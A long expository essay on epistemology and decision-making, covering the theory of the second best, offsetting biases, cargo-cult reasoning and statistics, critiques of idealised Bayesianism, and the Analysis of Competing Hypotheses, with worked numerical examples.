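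A person can also correct a single bias too far. In a preprint on choices between present and future benefits, Bayer models people who know that they favour the present and try to compensate. A modest correction helps them, but a large one can leave them worse off than before. The blog post *Opposing biases* quotes a similar warning about forecasters, that concentrating on overconfidence can lead to underconfidence and excessive changes of mind. Some forecasters were so open to alternatives that their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures summed to well over 1. The post adds that anyone who can appeal to opposing biases can explain almost any poor decision afterwards. It is also easy to defend a bias by supposing that an unseen bias offsets it, so that defence needs evidence of both biases.

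### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of the conditions for an ideal outcome from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". For example, perfectly competitive markets are efficient under strict conditions that real economies do not meet, and a government that satisfies as many of those conditions as it can will not necessarily make its economy more efficient.

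Their theorem concerns a quantity F that someone wants to maximise, subject to a constraint G on the variables that determine it. At the best point, every pair of variables must satisfy

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ,

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change as variable i increases. The left side is the rate at which one variable can replace another without changing F. The right side is the rate at which the constraint allows the exchange. If they differed, a small exchange would increase F.

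Daoust gives an example with quantities a, b and c of apples, bananas and cherries. Welfare is ab + bc + ca, and the constraint is a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1. The formulas treat bananas and cherries alike, and the ideal contains equal amounts of them. Suppose a tax, for example, makes the two sides of the condition for apples and cherries differ by a factor of two. The consumer could still satisfy the condition for bananas and cherries by keeping their amounts equal, but some unequal amounts would give higher welfare.

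| Choice | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Best choice under the tax | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |
| Equal bananas and cherries under the tax | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |

Keeping to the remaining ideal condition lowers welfare by only about 1% here. The theorem gives no general measure of this loss, which may be large or trivial.

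Daoust lists four requirements for applying the theorem. There must be a function to maximise, an initial constraint on it, and at least three continuous variables. The variables must also be impossible to optimise separately, because the best value of one depends on the values of the others. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, explain this last requirement with two medical examples. A patient who needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes should still use the rub if the pharmacy has run out of drops. Another patient needs pill A for his heart and pill B to control A's severe side effects. If pill B is unavailable, taking pill A alone may be a mistake. When the variables contribute separately, as the rub and the drops do, failing to meet one ideal condition gives no reason to abandon the others.

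A partial step can also fail when the benefit comes only from taking the full step. Hammerton and Patra imagine a saver whose adviser recommends paying $1,000 into a pension because the government will match it. She has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, she should pay in what she has. If it pays a lump sum only to people who contribute at least $1,000, her $900 earns nothing extra and she should keep it. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem applies only when value changes smoothly, so it does not cover the lump sum. Hammerton and Patra also correct a common misreading of the theorem. It shows that the second-best option might not resemble the ideal, but some philosophers have taken it to show that the second-best option cannot resemble the ideal.

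The mathematics is not specific to economics, and Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, applies it to political ideals. He supposes that a society's value is the product of its freedom, equality and security, each measured from 0 to 1, and that no society can have all three in full. In his ideal society, freedom is about 0.67 and equality and security are each about 0.76. If an obstacle upsets the ideal balance between freedom and security, the best available society also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality. But if the obstacle limits equality to 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and keep the ideal balance between freedom and security. Wiens concludes that the theorem implies surprising departures from the ideal only when an obstacle upsets a balance.

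Daoust notices that both ideal balances in the example reduce to the same equation, so a society that violates one also violates the other, and no theorem is needed to explain why. His fruit example avoids this flaw.

The limit on equality also matters more for the Approximation Thesis than Wiens's conclusion suggests. A society that kept security at its ideal level of 0.76 would have a value of at most 0.36, compared with 0.38 if it raised security. Bringing each variable as close as possible to its ideal value is therefore a mistake even in a case Wiens finds unsurprising. The mechanic would be in a similar position if her likelihood ratio were fixed at 3. For pumps whose light is on, her best prior odds would be 1:3, although the true odds are 1:9.

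### Applying the theorem to credences

Staffel's theory of degrees of rationality gives Daoust a function to optimise. In his example, Anna has credences in A, B and not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. Her credences in A and B should therefore multiply to 0.5, and her credences in B and not-B should sum to 1. Daoust squares the amount by which she misses each requirement and adds the results. He also assumes that her psychology limits which combinations of credences she can have, perhaps because strong opinions on some questions leave her less able to form them on others.

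Anna can still meet both requirements, with credences of 0.772 in A, 0.648 in B and 0.352 in B's negation. Daoust then adds an obstacle that blocks one of the mathematical relationships that hold at this ideal point. Anna's best credences become 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, which also violate the other relationship. They imply a credence of about 0.63 that A and B are both true, and her credences in B and its negation sum to about 0.94.

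We can see the reason for such compromises in a simpler case. Suppose a person knows that the chance of rain is 0.5, but a bias fixes her credence in rain at 0.7. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in no rain, while coherence requires 0.3. If both requirements count equally and we square the gaps as Daoust does, her best credence in no rain is 0.4. This misses each requirement by 0.1, so the squared gaps total 0.02. If she met one requirement exactly, she would miss the other by 0.2, and the total would be 0.04. Staffel herself had concluded that a thinker who cannot comply with one principle of rationality must sometimes violate others to be as rational as possible.

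But this verdict depends on treating coherence as valuable apart from accuracy. The expected Brier penalty for the person's credence in no rain is 0.25 if she follows her evidence, 0.26 if she compromises and 0.29 if she makes her credences coherent. If only accuracy matters, she should follow her evidence and accept the incoherence.

Daoust warns that the theorem applies to Bayesian reasoning only indirectly. In their usual form, the Bayesian requirements are either met or not, so they provide no continuous quantity to optimise. The usual theory also places no limits on the reasoner. Discussions of bounded rationality do consider limits, but mostly on the operations a mind can perform, such as how many inferences it can make. The theorem needs a constraint on the credences themselves, and it is hard to translate limits on operations into limits on credences.

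He adds that several well-known claims about second-best problems in epistemology do not fit the theorem. For example, Andy Egan argued that people who form beliefs unreliably may not be obliged to combine all their information into a single body of belief, even if ideal reasoners are. The ideals that Egan, Michael Titelbaum and Joshua DiPaolo discuss are lists of features, not the maximum of a function under a constraint. Their conclusions may still be right, but they need arguments that do not rely on the theorem.

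### Dividing scientific work

Daoust's other application is to communities of researchers, where better reasoning by each member can make the group less successful. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community should pursue incompatible theories at the same time, even if some are less plausible. Suppose ten scientists face a problem that either theory X or theory Y could solve. X is correct with probability 0.51 and Y with probability 0.49, and each scientist working on the correct theory has an independent 30% chance of finding the solution. If all ten work on the more probable theory, at least one finds the solution with probability 0.51 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 0.50. If five work on each theory, that probability rises to about 0.83.

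The community therefore does better if some scientists work on a theory they should consider slightly less probable. Kitcher suggested that the community might benefit if some of them were less clear-headed about the evidence. Clear-headed scientists could get the same result by agreeing to divide themselves between the theories. But if each insists on pursuing the theory she finds most credible, making them all better judges of evidence could reduce the community's chance of success.

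In a fuller model based on Kitcher's later work, Daoust considers the diversity of a community's methods, how far its members rely on one another's testimony, and how thoroughly they criticise one another. The value of each depends on the others. Scientists cannot criticise work they have not read or heard about, and critics with different methods find more objections. But diversity also makes it harder to rely on colleagues' testimony, because people who reason differently may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Since money and time are limited, a community that cannot achieve the ideal balance between two of these qualities may do better by giving up the ideal balance between the others.

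Nobody knows the exact form of the function, and the argument does not depend on it. Because the argument leaves that form open, a funding agency cannot use it to decide whether to pay for another conference, a new method or a replication. It shows only that what an ideal community would fund may not be the right choice for an actual one.

### Norms for fallible reasoners

DiPaolo argues, without relying on the theorem, that people who can make mistakes are subject to different norms from people who cannot. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, illustrates this with a restaurant bill. An ideal reasoner never makes a mistake in dividing a bill, so checking the result would waste her time, but ordinary people should sometimes check. Their norm requires something that she ought not to do, so it is not a relaxed version of hers.

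This creates a risk for anyone who adopts one habit of the ideal reasoner without her reliability. Suppose a diner makes a mistake when adding up 5% of her bills, and checking catches 90% of those mistakes. She ends up with the wrong total 0.5% of the time. With practice, she makes mistakes on only 2% of bills, so she stops checking. Making fewer mistakes and not checking both make her more like an ideal reasoner, but she now ends up with the wrong total four times as often.

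DiPaolo applies the distinction to disagreement. Suppose two people study the same evidence about a defendant, and one becomes confident that he is guilty and the other that he is innocent. Some philosophers hold that whoever assessed the evidence correctly should keep her opinion, while others hold that both should become less confident. According to DiPaolo, the first view describes what people ideally ought to do, and the second describes what they ought to do given that they might have made a mistake.

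Schwarz is inclined to agree but asks when the norms for fallible people should replace the ideal ones. DiPaolo thinks they should whenever a person is disposed to violate the ideal norm. Schwarz objects that she may violate it only because she doesn't try, in which case she should follow it. It is also unclear whether the relevant risk is her actual tendency to make mistakes or the risk her evidence suggests. An unreliable person may have good evidence that she is reliable, or vice versa. The difference matters for the diner, who can sensibly stop checking only if she knows how often she is wrong.

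### Trading coherence for accuracy

Thorstad (2021) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited reasoners have to choose between ways of thinking that tend to make their beliefs coherent and ways that tend to make them accurate. In a shorter piece, *Accuracy and Coherence*, he observes that people's beliefs are often accurate but not especially coherent. He has since written a paper about a related trade-off between complexity and coherence. Arvan (2025) introduced that paper in *David Thorstad (Vanderbilt University), "The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition"*.

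The conflict is easy to see if, as Thorstad believes, people often do best by using different heuristics for different problems. Suppose a forecaster judges the chance of rain in her town from the morning sky and the chance of rain anywhere in the county from a published forecast. Her estimates are 0.60 for the town and 0.55 for the county, which are incoherent because the town is in the county. If the best estimates from all the evidence are 0.55 for the town and 0.60 for the county, her squared errors total only 0.005. She could avoid the incoherence by using the seasonal average of 0.30 for both, but her squared errors would then total about 0.15.

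The accuracy-dominance argument still applies. If the forecaster moves both credences to 0.575, she becomes coherent and her squared errors fall to 0.00125. Coherence and accuracy therefore conflict only because of the methods and effort needed to achieve them. Repairing two credences is easy, but finding and repairing every conflict among thousands of connected opinions may be intractable. The forecaster could also use that time to gather evidence instead.

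How much accuracy people would gain by being more coherent is an empirical question. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they fail to learn to avoid it when it does. They add that some rules of behaviour lead to incoherence even though they suit the environment in which people use them. A lack of evidence of harm does not show that the harm is small. But a person who rarely meets a bookmaker able to exploit her has less reason to worry about Dutch books than about being wrong.

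### How often a correction backfires

None of these arguments shows that partial steps usually do harm. To see how often they might, we can measure the mechanic's errors in factors of 3, so that multiplying odds becomes adding errors. When the light is on, her prior odds are one factor too high and her likelihood ratio is one factor too low, so her errors are +1 and −1. In general, if one part of a reasoner's method has an error of x and the rest has a combined error of y, her total squared error is

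(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy.

Correcting x leaves a squared error of y². This makes her worse off only if the two errors have opposite directions and x is less than twice as large as y in size. If x is more than twice as large, correcting it helps even though x no longer offsets y.

Suppose each error has size 1 and their directions are independent, so they are as likely to add up as to cancel. The total squared error is then 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. Correcting one error always leaves a squared error of 1, so the correction increases the error in half of all cases but halves the average squared error. If both errors point the same way, as they might when both come from wishful thinking, correcting either one always helps.

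However, a reasoner's errors may not be independent if she has learned from her results. A mechanic whose prior odds were too high would have replaced too many pumps whose warning light was on. She might then have trusted the light less, until her judgments about those pumps came out right. Besharov likewise suggests that if good decisions tend to survive, a biased process may produce better decisions than we would expect from its separate biases. Offsetting errors are therefore more likely in a practised skill than in a method someone has just adopted.

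This might explain Yudkowsky's observation that people who start to study rationality may do worse before they do better. He did not measure the effect. If it is real, beginners may be removing errors that used to offset others. Or they may be slow and clumsy with unfamiliar methods, or too confident in what they have learned. Clumsiness should disappear with practice, but an error that is no longer offset will remain until the person corrects it too.

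The case for approximation is strongest when the reasoner can find a safe direction. De Bona and Staffel's result provides such a direction for incoherent credences, because a person can work out the nearest coherent credences from her own without knowing which propositions are true. The mechanic has a safe direction too. If she moves to prior odds of 1:5 and a likelihood ratio of 5, her credence stays at 0.5 when the light is on and falls from 0.1 to about 0.04 when it is off. But she can find this direction only by learning about both errors. Looking for incoherence would not help, because her credences are coherent in every row of the table.

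She could learn more by recording her results. After correcting only her likelihood ratio, she expects 15 of every 20 pumps with a lit warning light to be faulty. The true average is 10, and she would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so checking 20 such pumps would usually give her reason to doubt the correction. The light comes on for 18% of pumps, so she would have to inspect about 110 to find 20 with it lit. A record from before the correction would help her even more, because it would show that her old credence of 0.5 was right and that another error must have been offsetting the one she removed.

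A person deciding whether to emigrate has no such record. She can ask whether the parts of her reasoning affect the answer separately, like the rub and the eye drops, or depend on one another, like the two pills. If they depend on one another, she also needs to know the direction and rough size of her other errors. If she doesn't know this, correcting a mistake she has found is still a reasonable bet, provided she has no reason to think her errors offset one another. It is a worse bet if her old way of judging such matters has worked well for reasons she cannot explain.

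## Whether imitating the form of good reasoning brings its results

Someone who has no record of her past judgments can still write down a prior, multiply it by a likelihood ratio and report the result. Her reasoning will look like Bayesian updating, but its accuracy depends on where she got the numbers.

### Feynman's missing element

*Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1974 graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, describes Pacific islanders who had seen planes bring goods during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They built runways lined with fires, and a hut where a man sat with pieces of wood on his head like headphones. Everything looked right, but no planes landed. Feynman compared this to research that follows the visible forms of science but lacks something essential. By extension, cargo cult reasoning copies the visible steps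 of good reasoning but lacks what makes them work.

Anthropologists dispute the popular story. Lindstrom's *Cargo cults* (2018) explains that the term covered many different movements in Melanesia. Their followers typically hoped that ancestral spirits would bring goods, but some also wanted moral renewal or freedom from colonial rule. Most anthropologists have abandoned the term as misleading. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) traces accounts of such movements back to 1919, long before the wartime airfields. Feynman's argument about science does not depend on whether the story is accurate.

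Feynman thought the missing element was a demanding kind of honesty. He said a scientist should report everything that might make her result invalid, including other possible explanations and how she ruled them out. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that a brand of cooking oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but the advertisement omitted that no oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and that every oil does at other temperatures.

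Feynman's best example is a 1937 experiment in which a psychologist named Young tried to train rats to go to the third door along a corridor from wherever he released them. They kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young painted the doors to look alike, used chemicals to hide the smell of food, and covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the room, but they could still tell the doors apart. He then discovered that they were using the sound of the floor under their feet, and he stopped this by setting the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later experimenters kept running rats through mazes without sand and never mentioned Young's work. Their experiments looked the way an onlooker would expect, but they did not know what their rats were responding to.

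A biased decision about when to check can also spoil a series of careful measurements. Robert Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron was slightly too low because he had the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later physicists' results rose gradually towards the correct figure over several experiments. Feynman attributed this to physicists looking hard for a mistake when their results were far above Millikan's, but not when they were close to his.

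### How confidence can grow without accuracy

The numbers, tables and steps of a reasoning procedure are easy to see. It is harder to see whether the inputs are sound, whether the hypotheses include the true one, whether the reasoner learns how her conclusions turned out, and whether she would give them up. Someone who learns the procedure by watching may therefore pick up only the visible parts. Since people associate those parts with careful thinking, the learner and her audience will trust her conclusions more, even if they are no more accurate than before.

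Suppose a vehicle has two warning lights for the pump, and the mechanic doesn't know that a single sensor controls both. When they come on, she multiplies her prior odds of 1:9 that the pump is faulty by 9 for each light, which gives odds of 9:1, a credence of 0.9. But the second light added no information, so her credence should be 0.5. Half of the pumps whose lights are on are faulty, so her average squared error for these pumps is ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Although she applied Bayes' rule correctly at each step, her average error is the same as if she had ignored the lights and kept her original credence of 0.1.

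Invented likelihood ratios can be worse. A manager suspects an employee of leaking plans to a competitor. She starts at odds of 1:100 and lists five suspicious facts, such as his late nights at the office and his new car. She has no data about any of them, so she makes up one likelihood ratio and uses it for all five.

| Ratio for each fact | Combined ratio | Credence that he is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
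| 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 243 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.91 |

Hardly anyone could say from experience whether a leaker is twice or four times as likely as an innocent employee to work late, but her credence is 0.24 if she chooses two and 0.91 if she chooses four. If she is already convinced that he did it, four will probably seem about right to her, and she may then mistake a number that came from her suspicion for evidence that supports it.

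Correct likelihood ratios do not help a researcher who leaves out evidence. Suppose she runs ten tests of a hypothesis. Each comes out positive with probability ⅔ if the hypothesis is true and ⅓ if it is false, so a positive result doubles the odds and a negative one halves them. She starts at odds of 1:9 and gets three positive results and seven negative ones. Her odds should fall to 1:144, a credence below 0.01. If she counts only the positive results, she ends at 8:9, a credence of about 0.47. Anyone who sees only those three results in her report will make the same mistake, which is why Feynman wanted scientists to publish whichever way a test comes out.

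Bayes' rule also divides credence only among hypotheses that someone has thought of. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* observes that the rule contains no formula for generating new ones. A mechanic who considers only a faulty pump and a faulty sensor will divide all her credence between them, even if the real cause is a loose wire.

### Copying a reasoner with unlimited computing power

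These errors come from applying the procedure to bad inputs. Ngo's post describes a different problem, which is that some habits of an ideal Bayesian are good only for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. He criticizes the view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky among others, that the Bayesian ideal should guide our thinking about less capable reasoners. In his dialogue, Alice wants to calculate her credences to as many digits as she can, and Bob advises against it. Several of Alice's other suggestions would do more harm than a few unnecessary digits.

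Bob tells Alice that much of what she already regards as good reasoning approximates Bayesianism, so she should take Bayesianism more seriously. Alice replies that an ideal Bayesian doesn't update on old evidence, so if she copies one, these familiar examples should not change her mind. Bob objects that ignoring old evidence makes sense only for someone who has already worked out everything that follows from it. Einstein hadn't when he connected his theory with Mercury's orbit. Alice then asks whether she should consider as many sceptical hypotheses as she can, such as the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving her, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. Bob says this would waste her limited time.

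Alice's best suggestion is to stop testing her hypotheses by making predictions. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing from predicting a result, because it will update correctly once it sees the result. Bob answers that people are biased, and that committing to a prediction stops them from explaining the result away. If Alice copied the ideal here, she would lose one of the main protections against fooling herself, and Feynman regarded not fooling yourself as the first principle of science.

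Bob is left with the modest advice that Alice should keep updating on new evidence, think of her degrees of belief as probabilities, and start from base rates. She points out that statisticians who reject Bayesianism also use base rates, and that everyone knows they should change their minds when the evidence changes. Ngo agrees that such advice is useful but believes each piece should be judged on its own merits. He thinks connecting it to proofs about an ideal reasoner creates an illusion of objectivity.

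Ngo's explanation is that the ideal reasoner may not be reasoning at all. He imagines a machine with an enormous table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs it could receive over a million years. The machine would act perfectly by looking up each action, so studying it would teach us almost nothing about how to think. He argues that an ideal Bayesian also does something different from what people do when they think, because it simulates every logically possible universe.

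### Replies to Ngo

One commenter compares the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, a theoretical engine that converts heat into work as efficiently as the laws of physics allow. Nobody can improve a car by writing the equations of thermodynamics on its engine, but a good engine designer should know them. Similarly, a book about optics won't improve a person's eyesight, though it may help her work out that a line that looks bent is straight.

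A Carnot engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin turns half its heat into work, so a designer whose engine manages 35% between the same temperatures knows it can gain at most 15 more percentage points. But a Carnot engine reaches this efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, and a car engine that did the same would produce no power. Engineers can therefore use the ideal to measure a real engine and find its losses, but they would be mistaken to copy it part by part. The comparison answers the charge that the Bayesian ideal is useless to people, but it also supports Ngo's criticism of Bob's original advice to be more like that ideal.

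Another commenter replies sarcastically that if we can't learn from cases that match only in the limit, we will have to give up much of computer science, as well as thermodynamics, which treats matter as if it had infinitely many particles. Someone answers that this kind of idealisation doesn't always work. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in theory for very large matrices are impractical. On this view, each time we apply an idealisation to something new, we should expect to be shown that it works there.

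A third commenter offers one such demonstration. While working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, the commenter realised that its tangled code was in effect combining a prior with evidence. Bayesian reasoning implied that two exponents in the formula should be equal, but earlier programmers had let them differ and fitted them to data. The difference seemed to improve results only because some of the test data had also been used for training. The team corrected the test and made the exponents equal, and the program improved considerably.

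The Bayesian ideal helped the commenter notice something odd, and the improvement came after the team repaired its source of feedback. The final program still did not follow Bayes' rule exactly. The rule requires both exponents to be 1, but the team found that another value worked better. An exponent other than 1 can sometimes correct for overlapping evidence. If the mechanic gave each of her two lights an exponent of ½, she would multiply her odds by √9 × √9 = 9, the correct factor.

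### Why mastering the method is not enough

In *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, an essay on his website Meaningness, David Chapman asks why imitation fails and rejects two easy answers. He argues that poor equipment doesn't explain it, because he once landed at an Alaskan airport that consisted of a dry riverbed, cleared of its larger rocks, and a shed the size of a closet. A modern airport, meanwhile, would be useless without a competent crew. He doesn't think the imitators' lack of understanding explains it either. People ride bicycles without understanding how they work, and Chapman doubts that ground crews know any deep principles of running an airport.

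He thinks the honesty Feynman called for is part of what is missing, along with curiosity and courage. Researchers who ignored Young's discovery about the floor may have been honest but not curious enough about rats to find out what was going wrong. Admitting the problem would also have meant a lot of dull work with no reward.

Chapman's other answer is that a learner needs feedback from people who already have the skill. Someone learning to drive needs an instructor beside her to correct her mistakes, because reading a booklet and watching other drivers aren't enough to teach her to drive safely. Similarly, a new scientist joins a research group, takes on small tasks that the group needs done, and moves on to harder ones as she improves. Her colleagues have a reason to check her work because their own results depend on it.

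He adds that even if islanders learned every ground-crew procedure perfectly, no airline would use their airstrip, because nobody had certified it. This holds for airports, which need other people's cooperation, but not for beliefs. A self-taught mechanic whose credences match how often pumps fail is accurate whether or not anyone has certified her. She needs feedback to become accurate, but she can get some of it from the pumps themselves.

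### The null ritual and cargo-cult statistics

Psychologists' use of statistics is a well-documented case of people performing a method without the judgment it requires. Gigerenzer favours simple rules that ignore information when this improves accuracy, but he objects strongly to this simplification, which he calls the null ritual in *Statistical Rituals* (2018). The researcher assumes a null hypothesis, for example that a treatment makes no difference, and calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as hers if that hypothesis is true. She rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

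According to Science News' *Science is heroic, with a tragic (statistical) flaw*, textbook writers created the ritual by combining two incompatible theories, one by Ronald Fisher and the other by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Fisher wrote in 1956 that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same significance level in all circumstances. Gigerenzer complains that the ritual removes judgment exactly where statistical theories call for it.

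Many people who perform the ritual also misunderstand its result, believing that a p-value of 0.01 means a repeat of the experiment would succeed 99% of the time. In studies of 839 academic psychologists reviewed in *Statistical Rituals*, 20% of those who taught statistics held this belief, as did 39% of the other professors and lecturers. About two thirds of 991 students also held it.

The belief that a statistically significant result has at least a 95% chance of being significant again when the experiment is repeated can be far wrong. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments have a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. They will get about 50 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones. If they repeat those 95 experiments, about 25 of the first group and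 2 of the second will be significant again, or about 29% of the total.

Anyone who is almost certain that an experiment would replicate has little reason to repeat it, and psychologists rarely repeated experiments. Gigerenzer cites a 1959 analysis that found no replications of any of 362 articles, and later surveys that found a rate of about 1% or lower. That mistaken belief may not be the main reason replications were rare, since journals and employers have often preferred new results. Feynman recalled a psychology student at Cornell who wanted to test rats under new conditions. He advised her to repeat the original experiment first, so that she would know any difference came from the change she had made. Her professor refused, saying that somebody had already done that experiment and repeating it would waste her time.

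In 2018, Philip Stark and Andrea Saltelli, writing in the magazine Significance, used the name "cargo-cult statistics" for going through the motions of statistical analysis with little understanding of its assumptions. They apply it to Bayesian work too, where some researchers choose a prior out of habit and others try several after seeing the data and keep the one whose result they like. In the second case, Bayes' rule no longer applies. If the mechanic sees a warning light, decides that faults must be fairly common, raises her prior odds from 1:9 to 1:1 and then multiplies by 9, she has counted the light twice and is back at a probability of 0.9.

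Stark and Saltelli blame courses that teach calculation without context, and software that runs complicated analyses without checking whether they make sense. A company that added warnings might irritate its customers and lose them. Journals may also reject more reliable methods because reviewers don't recognise them. Stark and Saltelli draw mainly on their own experience, so they cannot say how common the practice is. They exaggerate when they write that such calculations are as likely to be valid as cargo cults were to bring planes. In the example above, 50 of the 95 significant results were correct, although only a tenth of the hypotheses tested were true.

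The practice survives because it helps get weak work published and because some journals require it. Researchers therefore get feedback on the form of their work rather than its truth, and those who respond sensibly to it will get better at the form.

### In defence of copying

Chapman argues that scientists start by imitating what other scientists do and only gradually come to see why it works, if they ever do. He thinks almost all of them get stuck at the imitation stage, but that nobody could skip it, because no one has a detailed theory of how science works.

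Copying can even be the safest policy for someone who does not know which details matter. ezyang (2011), in *On cargo culting and hacking*, recommends preserving as many superficial features as possible in this situation, in case one of them has a hidden connection to the result. For example, the experimenters Feynman criticised copied too little of Young's corridor. A student who copied it exactly, including the sand, would have controlled for the sound of the floor without knowing that it mattered.

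A checklist can help for the same reason. Its author knows which mistakes people tend to make, and a user can avoid them without knowing why each item is there. However, the user has to carry out the checks, because ticking every box from memory produces an identical sheet without protecting against the mistakes.

Rough numbers can also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one mechanic says that a pump is probably fine and another says that it could easily be faulty. If each writes down a prior and a likelihood ratio, they may discover that both use a likelihood ratio of 9 for the warning light but start from prior odds of a fault of 1:99 and 1:9. They therefore disagree only about how common faults are, which they can look up in the garage's records. The numbers do not need to be accurate for this, because the mechanics use them only to find out what to check.

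One of Ngo's critics similarly argues for teaching Bayes' theorem because it prompts people to ask what they believed beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Ngo replies that people compared old beliefs with new evidence long before Bayes, and that greater precision makes the theorem apply to fewer real situations. Who is right depends on whether people taught this way make better judgments, which trials of structured methods can test.

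### When to trust explicit reasoning

Anna Salamon, in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, observes that many people avoid thinking about certain subjects for fear of reaching a false conclusion, and she considers this fear partly justified. Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, acted on an elaborate theory about technology by killing people with bombs. Salamon suggests that his beliefs were no stranger than many people's, and that he was unusual mainly in acting on them. Most people follow habit and copy others, so errors in their theories do little damage. If they acted on everything they said they believed, they might bet their savings on an election because they felt 99% sure of the result.

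A commenter objects that her examples, which also include early Communists and people who fought religious wars, show the danger of putting ideals above personal gain, not of explicit reasoning. This seems right about some of them, but it does not apply to the person who bets her savings, because she is pursuing her own interests using a number she has no reason to trust.

Salamon suggests treating explicit reasoning like a friend who is often wrong. Someone who knows which subjects the friend is unreliable about can listen safely. She recommends using track records to decide when to rely on a theory, an expert, a custom or a hunch, and she warns against assuming that a practice is foolish because its followers defend it badly. When an argument and a gut feeling disagree, she advises keeping both in mind and trying to find out what each is based on. She also suggests approaching important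 questions from several directions and making plans that will still work if a favourite theory turns out to be false.

She also warns against beliefs that swing back and forth with the latest argument. A person who can predict which way her credence will move on average should move it now. The mechanic's original example, with one light, satisfies this requirement. The mechanic has an 18% chance of seeing the light and raising her credence to 0.5, and an 82% chance of not seeing it and lowering her credence to about 0.012. The average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.1, which equals her current credence.

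Salamon infers that if reading books in favour of a view would predictably win a person over, they should already lean towards it. A commenter replies that enough reading would shift his beliefs towards almost any view, whether or not it was true. In that case the predictable change reflects his suggestibility, and he would do better to correct for it than to shift his beliefs in advance.

### Telling a working procedure from its imitation

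The manager can check her reasoning about the leak against the requirement that credences should not move in a predictable direction. If working late is evidence that an employee is a leaker, then going home on time must be evidence that he isn't. She can ask herself whether she would also have been suspicious if he had gone home early every day. If so, she is not using his hours as evidence. Writing down the likelihood ratios before looking at the facts also helps, because she can't then adjust them to suit the answer.

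She can also vary the numbers she is unsure of. Her credence ranges from 0.24 to 0.91 as the likelihood ratio for each fact goes from 2 to 4, so she learns very little from the calculation beyond the ratio she chose. The mechanic's decision to replace a pump when one light comes on depends much less on the exact ratio. At the same prices as before, she should replace the pump at any credence above 0.2, and with prior odds of 1:9, any likelihood ratio above 2.25 puts her credence above that threshold.

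Better controls should not make a real effect disappear. Feynman noted that as researchers into extrasensory perception improved their methods in response to criticism, the effects they found shrank until they vanished. He also wanted a theory to account for something besides the facts that suggested it.

A record of results is again the most direct test. A mechanic who counts one sensor twice would usually find her mistake by checking just ten pumps with both lights on.

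Such tests are hardest to run where people most need explicit reasoning. In *When is rationality useful?*, Ngo argues that reasoning techniques help people avoid mistakes more than they help them produce good ideas. He thinks these techniques are least useful when mistakes do little harm and are instructive, as in learning chess, and most useful in subjects such as philosophy, where people get little feedback from others or from events. Without feedback, a person who has only learned to imitate good reasoning may never find out that they are only imitating it.

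The manager can still test her method on cases where she has no stake in the answer. For example, she could look for the same five suspicious facts among the rest of her staff. If she finds that ten people, including the man she suspects, fit the description equally well, and only one person can be the leaker, those facts alone cannot justify a credence above 0.1 that he is the leaker.

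## Experiments that teach people procedures of good reasoning

Researchers can test whether learning a structured procedure improves people's judgment by teaching it to some people and not to others, then scoring both groups' answers. Intelligence agencies are particularly interested in the result. Structured techniques became a standard part of analysts' training after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and in 2004 an American law required their use.

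### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

One of the best-known techniques is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for American intelligence analysts. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Heuer's own account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and British and American government handbooks recommend it.

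The analyst lists every hypothesis and every relevant piece of evidence, then draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece. In each cell she marks whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with the hypothesis, with a double mark if strongly so. She deletes rows that do not help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up the inconsistent marks in each column. She judges the hypothesis with the fewest to be the most likely. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports it, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

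Like Bayesian reasoning, this compares how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, but the scoring ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Suppose four facts are each three times as probable if hypothesis A is true as if B is true, and a fifth is three times as probable if B is true as if A is true. Together they multiply the odds of A against B by 3⁴/3 = 27. But if the fifth fact is strongly inconsistent with A and mildly inconsistent with B, and the other four are inconsistent with neither, B scores better on the grid. The grid also omits prior odds.

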